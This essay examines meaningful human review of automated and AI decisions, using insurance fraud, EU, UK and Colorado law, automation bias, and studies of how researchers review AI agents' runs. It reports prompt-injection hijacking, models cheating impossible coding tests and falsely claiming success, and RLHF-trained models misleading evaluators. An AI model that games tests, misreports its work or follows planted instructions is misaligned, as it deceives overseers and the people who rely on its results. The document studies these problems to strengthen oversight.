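The 17% is a rough estimate, since a result from 52 cases is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 9% and 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

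A human reviewer could make the same mistake about consent. The user who gave the instruction knows what it meant and can settle the matter at once. A colleague who reviews the action later has only the words, as the classifier does, and may mistake something in the conversation for approval. The colleague should ask what the user agreed to before judging whether the action was sensible.

Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous. It may be too eager to complete the task, or it may misjudge the consequences. Someone may have hijacked it by planting instructions in a file or web page. Or the model may be pursuing a goal of its own, which Anthropic said it did not then see in practice. Blocking the action is the right immediate response in all four cases, but the reviewer's next step depends on the cause. A clearer instruction may be enough after an honest mistake,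 while a hijacking also requires the reviewer to find the planted text and distrust whatever else the agent did after reading it.

### Opponents who choose the case

Someone who wants a wrong decision can choose which case to submit, so average accuracy is a poor guide to risk. Suppose an insurer receives 9,000 claims of 100 equally common types. Its system makes a mistake on half the claims of one type and on 1 in 200 of the rest, which comes to about 90 mistakes, or an overall error rate of about 1%. If a fraudster discovers the weak type and submits 200 more claims of that type, the system will get about 100 of them wrong. These claims add about 2% to the total but more than double the number of mistakes.

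Honest customers do not look for the type of claim the insurer is most likely to misjudge, so its losses from them depend on the average error rate across all claims. Losses from fraudsters depend more on the worst error rate they can find and how often they can exploit it.

Scott Clayton, head of claims fraud at Zurich's UK business, warns that fraudsters know more and more about how the claims process works (McGee, 2026, *Zurich warns fraudsters are getting better at exploiting 'weak' spots*). Every decision can teach them something. A refusal with a full explanation helps an honest customer correct a mistake, but it also shows a dishonest one what the insurer checks. Auto mode has a similar tension. When the classifier blocks an action, it gives the agent its reason so that the agent can find a safer way to proceed. To guard against an agent that keeps pushing for the same result, the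 system stops and calls in a person after 3 refusals in a row or 20 in total.

An insurer that tests its threshold only once will not know for long how well it works against fraud, because the pattern of fraud can change quickly. *Fraudulent insurance claims continue to top 1 billion*, from the Association of British Insurers, a trade body, reports that members detected over 98,400 fraud-related claims in 2024. That was 12% more than the year before, but their total value rose by only 2%, to £1.16 billion, so the average value fell by about 9%. In 2025 the average rose. *Insurance fraud hits £1.34bn as criminals target bigger payouts* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the value of detected fraud grew by 14% while the number of fraudulent claims fell. These figures leave out undetected fraud, and part of any change may come from insurers looking in different places.

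A deferral rule based on confidence sends routine cases straight to payment, so an opponent has good reason to make a case look routine. The adversarial cases that reach a reviewer are then the ones that looked suspicious, and the more skilful ones may never get there. Aviva (2026), one of Britain's largest insurers, found more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025, including those of its newly acquired Direct Line brands. In its own UK business, Aviva reports a move away from staged collisions and towards exaggerated claims for repairs, hire cars and injuries. The value of the motor fraud it detected rose by 39%. Unlike a staged collision, an exaggerated claim is mostly true, and its invoices and photographs may largely be real.

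Some adversaries try to deceive the human reviewer as well as the AI. *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), from the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, points out that insurers pay for damage to cars and property on the basis of images, and that AI models can now produce photorealistic ones. Aviva reports a growing number of claims with AI-generated pictures or altered documents, especially in motor insurance. Looking harder at such a picture may make a reviewer more confident that it is real.

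Evidence from outside the file is more useful. In one of Aviva's cases, fraudsters deliberately caused a crash and claimed £470,000 for injuries and hire cars. Video showed that none of the witnesses who appeared in court had been at the scene, and the case collapsed. The witnesses' accounts might have been consistent with one another, but the fraudsters did not control the source of the video.

An opponent can also harm review by overloading it. In the earlier example with 10,000 claims, staff had 333 hours for 1,000 hard claims, or 20 minutes each. If 500 more suspicious claims arrive, staff have just over 13 minutes for each, or must leave a third of the queue waiting. Even if staff reject the added claims, the other claims get a worse review. Honest claimants can have the same effect. Afane and colleagues describe how US unemployment systems broke down under the volume of claims during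 the pandemic, mainly because officials could not establish the facts fast enough.

Selecting some cases for review at random is useful because a fraudster who learns which claims the threshold lets through still cannot predict which of them will be picked. The reviewer still has to recognise the fraud, so a random check would add little if the reviewer only reread the same file.

### Errors that survive human approval

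Reviewers can face a similar problem when nobody is trying to deceive them. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that training an AI system to win human approval leaves it with the errors that people are least likely to notice. Their paper is about plans to let AI agents do a growing share of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend.

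Under such a plan, each generation of agents would help assess the next and produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the new agent is to be secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Bowkis and colleagues set aside the risk that the agents sabotage this work, and argue that even honest agents could produce a convincing assessment that is badly wrong.

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. People can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they cannot say exactly how they know. On hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, human judgement is also systematically flawed. These are worse than ordinary cases with a vague rule, in which reviewers may at least realise that they are unsure. Asking more reviewers may not help either, because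 they can share the same mistaken view. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of 19th-century physicists, who widely accepted that light travelled through a substance called the aether.

One such task is deciding what a test of a model's honesty shows about how the model will behave in situations too dangerous to try out. Another is combining many pieces of evidence that may share a flaw. Suppose ten studies all conclude that an agent is safe, and each has an independent 1 in 5 chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is then about 1 in 10 million. But if all ten depend on the same assumption, with a 1 in 20 chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 1 in 20.

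Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human research also contains errors, but give five reasons why reviewers may find errors in AI agents' research harder to spot. The most important for other kinds of review is optimisation pressure. Training on human feedback rewards whatever looks right to the people judging it. For example, a system might make 100 errors, of which reviewers notice 80. If training removes 75 of the visible errors and none of the hidden ones, 5 visible and 20 hidden errors remain. The system now makes a quarter as many errors, but reviewers catch only 20% of them instead of 80%. A manager who sees reviewers finding few mistakes could conclude that the system is safer than it is.

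The agents may also make what the paper calls alien mistakes, which differ from those people make. Reviewers may miss even easily corrected ones because they do not think to look for them. For instance, an agent might give a file a name that reveals to the model under test that it is being tested, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do.

Agents that share training data and methods are likely to share errors, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent researchers. AI can also produce so much research that a safety assessment may draw on far more studies than a human one would, with more hidden links between them. Reviewers may have to read faster to keep up. The safety of very advanced AI may also depend on arguments that people cannot follow, in which case a reviewer could not find a mistake even with unlimited time.

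Much of this is argument, supported by examples. Bowkis and colleagues cite evidence that current models make serious errors on difficult work, including convincing but false proofs. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. But people detected these errors, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. The examples show that models produce misleading work, but not that reviewers miss more errors in AI research than in human research.

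The claim about shared errors has some independent support, because Shi and colleagues found that two models' errors overlapped more than those of a model and a group of people. The claim about arguments that people cannot follow is a prediction about systems that do not yet exist. Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments to test their case, such as having one team hide errors in a collection of research papers while another tries to find them, but they did not run any.

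An earlier experiment tested optimisation pressure directly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that rewards answers people prefer. They then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. The training made the models no better at the tasks, but it raised the rate at which people approved incorrect answers by 24.1% on questions about long stories and by 18.3% on programming problems.

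These results are weaker than they first appear. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer. The program that scored the answers was not given the stories either, so the model could raise its score only by making its answers sound right.

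Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated one version of the story experiment with a newer model, the full stories and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%, the rate expected from guessing. They did not repeat the part with human judges or retrain the models on the programming problems, where the cuts affected about a third. They accept that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead, but object that the experiment gives little evidence of how strong the effect is in normal training.

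The flaw suggests that the effect should be strongest when a judge cannot see the underlying evidence and so can reward only a convincing account of it. A claims reviewer who reads only a summary of the file is in a similar position. If the insurer then trains its system on that reviewer's approvals, the system's summaries may improve more than its decisions.

The argument applies less fully to insurance than to the safety of advanced AI. Bowkis and colleagues stress that in most fields people can find and correct an error later, while an overoptimistic safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. An insurer can survive a wrong payment and audit a sample of its decisions, but an audit corrects the system only if the auditors look at evidence that the original reviewers did not.

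### A claim that is both ambiguous and adversarial

Many dishonest claims start with a real loss. Aviva detected 15% more fraud in its home insurance business in 2025, much of it hidden in otherwise legitimate claims where customers exaggerated the damage, the repairs or the value of their belongings. When Aviva finds such fraud, it may reject the entire claim. In *The changing face of insurance fraudsters*, Worsfold (2026) reports that insurers find it increasingly hard to tell deliberate deception from opportunism and financial hardship.

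Suppose a pipe bursts and floods a customer's home. The customer claims £9,000, including £1,800 for a ruined laptop, but has no receipt for the laptop. The reviewer finds similar laptops for £900. Nobody disputes the rest of the claim. The insurer should pay £8,100 if the customer made an honest mistake about the laptop, but it may pay nothing if the customer lied.

The claim has all three sources of ambiguity. The reviewer does not know the exact model of the laptop. The policy may be unclear about whether "value" means the price of a new laptop or a used one. And the insurer wants to help a family with a flooded home quickly, but also to discourage fraud. The claim may also be adversarial, in which case the customer has a reason to keep the first two questions open.

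The reviewer can start with questions whose answers do not depend on the customer's honesty. The shop or the manufacturer may be able to confirm the model, and the insurer can decide what "value" means for all its customers. If the laptop cost £1,800 new and the policy covers replacement, the discrepancy disappears and there is no reason to suspect the customer. If it remains, the reviewer still knows only that the figure is too high. Meanwhile, the insurer can pay for urgent repairs if its rules allow it to pay part of a claim before deciding the rest.

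Afane and colleagues recall that in 2015 Michigan's automated unemployment system falsely accused more than 20,000 people of fraud without adequate evidence. Many lost part of their wages or their tax refunds before the errors were discovered. The system had no way to detect that information was missing, so it treated ambiguous cases as adversarial ones.

An inflated figure can also come from someone other than the customer. Aviva reports that a small number of unscrupulous loss assessors, whom customers hire to prepare their claims, exaggerate repair costs and the value of belongings. An honest customer can therefore submit an adversarial claim, so the reviewer needs to find out who supplied the £1,800 figure before deciding whether to reject the rest of the claim.

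## Why a person must decide: law and responsibility

Allianz has a person decide every Australian food claim, although a deferral rule based on accuracy alone would not require it. Laws in several places now push organisations towards similar arrangements for decisions about jobs, loans and benefits.

Requiring a person to decide can make decisions less accurate. Suppose software is right on 96% of one type of loan application and staff are right on 93%. Learning to defer would leave most of these applications to the software. If staff must decide them all, the errors in 1,000 applications rise from 40 to 70. Whoever makes such a rule must value something besides fewer errors, or expect people and software together to do better than either alone.

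### European and British law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

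Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In guidelines finalised in 2018, European data protection authorities said that having a person rubber-stamp a decision is not enough to avoid the article, which would otherwise offer little protection. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract.

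The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the British version of Article 22. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, had already described such involvement in its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection*. Reviewers must weigh up the system's recommendation and consider all the available input data as well as other factors. They also need the authority and competence to go against the system. If they routinely agree with it and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated.

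Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

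These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that the Commission proposed postponing some duties, including human oversight, and the amendment is now in force. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits. Annex III also includes the pricing of life and health insurance, but not the handling of pet or home insurance claims. For AI in products under EU safety law, the date is August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

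### Colorado's burden of proof

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies when an automated system's output "materially influences" a decision in fields such as employment, housing, lending, public benefits and insurance, including insurance claims. Someone who receives an unfavourable decision can then ask for meaningful human review, which the organisation must provide as far as is commercially reasonable. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state's rules under the law also cover debt collection and set out when a company may decline a review.

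Rules that Colorado's attorney general adopted in November 2026 make it harder for employers to avoid the law by pointing out that a recruiter made the final choice. The central provision, quoted in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), presumes that a system's score, rank, classification or recommendation about a person materially influenced the result if the employer reviewed it before or during the decision.

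In one example in the rules, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's own review. If the manager just hires the top name on a ranked list, the employer has no such evidence. To rebut the presumption, employers can show that the person deciding analysed substantial other information and had the necessary time, authority and expertise. They can also point to a decision that went against the system's output.

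The reference to time was added after August, when the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two versions of the presumption, neither of which mentioned it. Under one version, an employer could show that the decider had recorded a judgement before seeing the output. The other, which is closer to the adopted wording, relied on independent analysis, authority and knowledge of the subject. A judgement recorded beforehand is stronger evidence of independence, because people may not know how much a score influenced them. But it requires the reviewer to do the whole job before seeing the machine's answer, so the machine saves much less work.

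The presumption determines whether the law covers the tool, not whether the employer discriminated. So if an employer proves that its recruiter decided independently, a rejected candidate has no right under this law to a second human review. Article 22 has a similar structure, and so do California's rules, which also start on 1 January 2027. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), California's rules do not cover a system if a reviewer knows how to interpret its output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. All three laws give organisations a reason to make the first human decision a real one, but also to exaggerate how thorough it was.

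Colorado's exemptions leave gaps in the kinds of case reviewers often receive. The law does not cover tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review, although a summary that omits a crucial document can mislead a reviewer as badly as a wrong score. It also exempts activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, so a customer may have fewer rights if an insurer blocks a claim as suspicious than if it refuses the claim for an ordinary reason.

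It is unclear when Colorado can enforce the law. Staney reported in early December that the rules were not yet final, and that a court order had suspended enforcement until two weeks after a ruling in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI. According to the National Law Review, xAI and the attorney general jointly requested the suspension during a challenge to the state's previous AI law, and the new law removes many provisions xAI objected to. Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, and organisations have 60 days to correct a violation.

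### Information, time, skill and authority

These laws suggest a working definition: review is meaningful if the reviewer has the information, time, skill and authority to change the result. Lawmakers most easily overlook time. The definition the Colorado General Assembly passed requires the reviewer to have authority, training, primary evidence and an understanding of the system's limits, and not to default to the system's output. Neither that definition nor Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions time.

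Suppose an insurer's system recommends refusing a claim for water damage because the policy covers only sudden leaks and this one was gradual. A plumber's report shows that the leak was in fact sudden, so the recommendation is wrong. The table shows what happens if the reviewer lacks just one of the four conditions.

| Missing condition | What happens | What the insurer's log shows |
|---|---|---|
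| Information | The reviewer sees only a summary that leaves out the report | Refusal approved |
| Time | The report is on page 31, and the reviewer has two minutes for the whole file | Refusal approved |
| Skill | The reviewer reads the report but does not understand what it implies about the leak | Refusal approved |
| Authority | The reviewer knows the refusal is wrong but can only add a comment | Refusal issued, with a comment |

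The customer is wrongly refused every time. The first three log entries look just like those from a careful review, so a record of approvals cannot show that the reviews were meaningful. Extra time or skill will not help a reviewer find a report missing from the file unless they also have the authority to contact the plumber. Reviewers therefore need the authority to ask questions and delay a decision, as well as to reverse it.

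An organisation might instead count how often reviewers disagree with the system. An August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) treated a full reversal as a sign that a review was meaningful. But if a system is right 98 times in 100, a perfect reviewer who checks 30 cases has about a 55% chance of finding nothing to reverse, and would then look less independent than a reviewer who reversed decisions at random.

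The draft has more useful provisions on authority. Where feasible, the reviewer must be someone who did not make the original decision and does not work under the person who did. Senior managers must not steer the outcome, and the organisation must protect the reviewer from retaliation. It must also record the reviewer's training, the evidence available, the times of the review and the reasons for the result.

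One of the draft's examples, however, does not fit well with the law's requirement to consider primary evidence. A shop's system refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer finds that the system worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, and need not look further. This confirms that the software applied the threshold correctly, but not that the threshold was sensible or that the customer was a poor risk.

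### Green and Elish on the limits of oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, his 2022 paper, surveys 41 policies and concludes that people are unable to perform the oversight expected of them and that such policies create "a false sense of security". An agency can justify a faulty or controversial system by saying that a person will catch its mistakes. When the person fails to do so, the agency and the company that sold the system can avoid responsibility.

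Green would place the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting a system, the agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide evidence that people can oversee it in the proposed way. The public would then have a say in whether to go ahead. Colorado's presumption also requires evidence from the organisation, but only about what one decision-maker did in a particular case, not about whether people can generally oversee the algorithm.

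In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares people who work with automated systems to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The nearest person, such as an overseer, takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a control room light suggested it was closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators still took much of the blame.

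A reviewer who never sees the plumber's report on an insurance claim lacks information needed to decide it. The insurer's log may record which reviewer approved a refusal, but not which manager allowed two minutes for each file or which engineer designed the summary. If the insurer later investigates, the reviewer is the easiest person to blame.

### Appeal, explanation and redress

Supporters of human review can accept much of this criticism and still want someone to be answerable for a decision. A customer whose insurer refuses a claim needs an explanation, a chance to appeal to someone who can change the decision, and redress if it was wrong. A reviewer can help with all of these even if they are no more accurate than the machine.

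Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 refusals, of which 60 are wrong. A reviewer who rereads the same files and is no more accurate than the machine may introduce as many errors as they correct. But if 25 of the wrongly refused customers appeal and each supply a document the system never had, the reviewer can use those documents to correct the 25 decisions. Customers can supply the right evidence only if they know why the insurer refused their claims.

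Kerry Thornhill, a master's student who commented on Colorado's draft rules, makes a similar point in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. Thornhill argues that people invited to appeal also need to know what the decision was based on, so that they can look for mistakes in it and raise an objection that could change the result.

The Colorado Department of Law's draft gives the example of a property company whose software predicts that a tenant will not pay the rent, partly because of past breaches of the rental agreement. The tenant obtains the data and finds that it omits that the landlord had investigated some of the alleged breaches and cleared the tenant. Running the software again would not help, because it would still lack this information. The reviewer therefore has to consider the tenant's evidence directly. Where possible, the company must also suspend its decision until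 the review is finished. Such a pause could have helped the people whom Michigan's unemployment system falsely accused of fraud.

According to Staney, the adopted rules require an organisation to finish a review within 45 days of the request and forbid AI from assisting in it. The ban prevents a second model from repeating the first one's mistake, but it also means the reviewer gets no AI help with a long file.

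The case for appeal and redress does not justify having a person approve every decision. An insurer could automate its simple payments and still give customers a proper appeal when it refuses their claims. Nor does the reviewer have to answer for mistakes, since the GDPR, the EU AI Act and Colorado's law place their main duties on organisations. But an employer may still discipline a reviewer who approved a bad decision, so Elish's concern remains. Colorado's draft protection against retaliation mainly helps reviewers who overrule the system, and may not help one who missed an error.

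### When the reviewer is at fault

Whether reviewers deserve blame for approving a machine's mistake depends on what they could have known and done. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish a weak form of automation bias from a strong one. In the weak form, people follow the machine without consulting readily accessible evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, they know about the evidence and follow the machine anyway.

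A claims reviewer shows weak automation bias by approving the refusal without opening the plumber's report, despite having 20 minutes and easy access to it. Jovchevski and colleagues associate this with negligence. A reviewer shows strong automation bias by reading the report, understanding that it points to a sudden leak, and still approving the refusal, assuming the system must know better. Jovchevski and colleagues object that this reviewer has given up the judgement the job requires.

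The result alone may not show which form occurred. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1992 flight simulator study in which an automated checklist wrongly told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots using it, 75% shut that engine down, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. Some may not have looked at the other instruments, while others may have seen the readings and dismissed them.

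Trusting the machine over contrary evidence can also be reasonable. Suppose the insurer's system is right about 950 of 1,000 leaks. Plumbers' reports contradict it in 40 of the 50 cases it gets wrong, but also in 95 of those it gets right. The system is right in 95 of these 135 disagreements, or about 70%, so a reviewer who had to choose at once would do better to follow it. But a 30% chance of wrongly refusing the claim is a good reason to call the plumber first. A reviewer who has time to call and does not is at fault for ending the investigation too early.

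Jovchevski and colleagues argue that errors caused by an unreasonable workload can fall outside automation bias. Their example is Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza to produce lists of potential targets. Analysts reportedly sometimes spent only a few seconds on each target. In their view, if the analysts did not have enough time to check the targets, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system. That places responsibility on the people who decided how to use it, including those who set the pace of the work.

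A heavy workload does not excuse everything a reviewer does. A reviewer who signs a statement that they considered all the evidence, knowing that two minutes was too short to read the file, misleads the customer and anyone who later investigates the decision. An honest reviewer would record that the review was incomplete or refuse to approve the decision, but they can do that safely only if their employer will not punish them for it.

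## What a reviewer must reconstruct

A reviewer with enough time, the whole file and the authority to change the result still has to decide what to check. One option is reconstruction, which means working out afterwards how the system reached its decision and whether the grounds for it hold. How much reconstruction a review needs depends on what the reviewer is trying to find out.

### Three questions about one decision

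A reviewer can ask whether a result is correct, how the system reached it, and whether that method was justified. Suppose a policy covers roofs "in good repair" against gusts above 55 miles per hour. An AI agent recommends paying £2,400 to a customer in Newport, Wales. It mistakenly looked up the weather in Newport on the Isle of Wight and found a gust of 62. By chance, gusts in the Welsh town reached 60 that night.

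One reviewer looks up the Welsh weather, studies the photographs and the roofer's invoice, and concludes that the payment is correct, but misses the mix-up because they never open the run record. Another reads the run record and can list every search the agent made, but doesn't check which Newport the searches covered. This reviewer knows how the agent reached its recommendation, but not whether the method was sound or the payment is correct. A third sees that the method was unsound because the agent searched for the wrong town, but can't tell whether the payment is correct without looking up the Welsh weather.

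A justified method can also produce a wrong result. If the agent had used the nearest Welsh weather station, a faulty instrument there might have shown 60 on a night when gusts reached only 40. A reviewer can therefore judge a method without knowing whether the result is correct, but must know what the method was.

For a single payment, it may be enough to know that the result is correct, but an insurer deciding whether to keep using the agent also needs to know whether its method is sound. Suppose the agent confuses two towns in 50 of 1,000 storm claims, and in 40 of those the storm hit both towns. Reviewers who check only results will find 10 errors. They would have to check the method to discover that the same fault affected all 50 claims, and that claims like the other 40 could be decided wrongly after the next storm.

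### What a participant knows and an outsider lacks

Suppose a colleague handled the roof claim and then moved to another job. The table lists four things the colleague knew that the next person may not find in the file.

| What the colleague knew | In the roof claim | What the file contains |
|---|---|---|
| The aim as understood at the time | A manager wanted small storm claims paid within a day | The standard instructions for all claims |
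| Options dropped | The colleague considered sending a surveyor but thought the claim too small | No surveyor's report |
| Assumptions made early | The house was ten years old, so the colleague took the roof to be in good repair | No mention of the roof's condition |
| Evidence seen and set aside | One photograph seemed to show old moss under the slipped tiles, but it was blurred | The photograph, without comment |

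The file looks complete, and the reviewer cannot tell from it that the roof's condition was ever in question. An AI agent's run record may fill some of these gaps. Much of the rest appears only in the agent's reasoning text, which may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

Reviewers who start from a finished result also work in the opposite direction from the person or system that produced it. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025), in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, call this backward reasoning and warn that it can introduce bias. A reviewer who already knows that the agent recommends payment may look for reasons to pay. Some designs ask reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the machine's, but Holmberg and colleagues point out that these reviewers still have to make sense of the machine's output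 afterwards, with their first answer as an anchor. Their paper is a conceptual argument and reports no experiment.

### Naur on what documents leave out

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that documents could never be enough, however good they were. He claimed that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary.

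His first example is a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. One group had written a good compiler, and a second group wanted to extend it for a slightly larger programming language. The second group received the full annotated program text, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice from the first group. In several major cases, the second group still proposed additions that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity, although the existing design already had facilities for the job and the documentation discussed them at length. The original programmers spotted these mistakes at once and suggested simple solutions.

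Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without that advice. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but additions had made it useless.

Naur calls what the first group had a "theory", a term he takes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone with a theory can do something well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers with the theory of a program can explain how each part relates to the world outside, why each part is as it is, and how best to change the program when the world changes. Naur argues that no document can fully express this knowledge, because it depends on recognising when a new situation resembles an old one, and people can't reduce that skill to rules, just as they can't write down how they recognise a face.

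Naur's two cases, drawn from his own experience and that of people he knew, are thin evidence for a claim about all documents. The second group also had a harder job than most reviewers, because it had to extend the design, whereas a claims reviewer only has to judge one decision. But reviewers still need to know why a decision was made, and people usually find that out by asking whoever made it, which may not be possible when an AI agent did the work.

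Some recent writers reject Naur's conclusion. Monperrus (2026), in *Knowledge as Code*, argues that knowledge can exist outside anyone's mind, and that code is an especially good place for it because a computer can check the knowledge by running the code. One of his examples is a simplified program for calculating radiation doses, which contains a figure measured on a particular treatment machine and a test that repeats the measurement and fails if the calculated dose is off by 2% or more. Anyone can run the test, including someone who never met the programmer. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) presents another objection, that well-written prose can convey the theory of a program very effectively.

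The radiation test is a good way to check whether the dose is correct. It does not explain why the programmer considered an error of just under 2% acceptable, although a comment in the code could. The objection from good prose is harder to reconcile with Naur's compiler, since the second group missed facilities that the documents described at length. Recent studies of AI agents have looked both at whether a record contains the relevant facts and at whether a reviewer can find and use them.

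### Twelve researchers and their agents

Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who used AI coding agents daily or almost daily, in fields including AI, economics and neuroscience. They gave an agent a complex task, left it to work, and came back to a finished run. The table groups the participants by the longest run they described as typical.

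| Longest typical run | People | Time each person spent making sense of a run |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1 | 30 minutes to 1 hour |
| 4 hours | 5 | 1 to 2 hours for three people, 1 to 3 hours for one, 30 minutes to 1 hour for one |
| 8 hours | 4 | 1 to 2 hours for two people, 30 minutes to 2 hours for one, 2 hours or more for one |
| More than 19 hours | 2 | 2 hours or more for both |

Nine of the 12 researchers usually spent at least an hour understanding what the agent had done. This time increased more slowly than the length of the runs, and the researcher with the shortest runs spent longer understanding them than the agent spent working. These figures are the researchers' own estimates, and they do not measure how much anyone understood by the end.

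All 12 struggled to work out what the agent had decided and why. A written plan did not solve the problem, because it left open which ideas the agent would pursue and how it would resolve ambiguities. One engineer confirmed that an agent had followed the intended plan but later found an error in how it had carried out the plan. One researcher saw an agent discard promising hypotheses for no visible reason.

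Some small errors had large effects. One researcher found by accident that an agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000, which would make the random error in an average about ten times as large. In another case, a single wrong condition in the code invalidated an entire experiment, and the researcher caught it only because they knew the field well enough to find the result suspicious. Since the researchers found these errors through luck or expertise, we cannot tell from the interviews how many similar ones they missed.

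### The same record in two forms

Suh and colleagues then built Atlas, a workspace that displays an agent's run as a tree. The research goal is at the root, and the branches show the directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, along with the reasons it recorded. Users can also arrange the papers, hypotheses, experiments and findings in six ways, including a table and a timeline, and trace each item back to the step that produced it.

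To test it, 14 researchers each submitted two research goals, and an agent worked on each goal for an average of 84 minutes. A run produced about 170 items, most of them papers, and included about 22 options that the agent postponed and 6 that it ruled out. Each researcher reviewed one run in Atlas and the other in a standard workspace with a chat panel and a document viewer. They had 20 minutes for each review, and half used Atlas first.

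The researchers' median rating for how well they could understand the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 with the standard workspace. Their median rating for making sense of what the run had produced was 6.0 with Atlas and 4.0 with the standard workspace. They reported a workload of 8.8 with Atlas and 12.0 with the standard workspace, on a scale of 0 to 20. Ratings for connecting the work to the research goal improved less, and five people gave both workspaces the same score.

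The standard workspace contained the same information about abandoned options in the agent's running account of its work, but people often failed to find it. This resembles the trouble with Naur's compiler and suggests that some of what an outsider lacks may already be in the record, in a form that is hard to use.

Suh and colleagues measured what people reported, not whether they caught more errors, and they say the study does not establish any gain in accuracy. All 14 researchers felt more confident about what to do next when they used Atlas. That is an improvement only if their choices were also better, which the study did not measure. Some found the two workspaces equally useful for judging whether the findings addressed the goal or contradicted one another.

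Six of the researchers went on using Atlas for about a week. One had concluded from the agent's chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to obtain the intended dataset. Although this is only one case, a reviewer who read just the summary would have approved the mistake.

A smaller study, *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), did measure accuracy. Eight people answered questions about agents' runs using either a new visual display or an existing one. With the new display, they took an average of 90 seconds per question instead of 145 and got 93% right instead of 80%, though one very low score with the existing display accounts for part of the difference in accuracy. The questions were about facts in the record, such as how the agent had spent its time, so participants had to find out what an agent did but did not have to judge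 whether its work was right.

### Which questions a run record can answer

Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *Information Needs in Code Review*, examined what a reviewer could learn from a run record even if it were displayed perfectly. In code review, a programmer reads a proposed change before it becomes part of a program. Earlier research, based on 900 review discussions, had identified seven things reviewers need to know. Estes and colleagues added four that matter especially when an agent wrote the change, and compared all 11 with what an agent's record contains.

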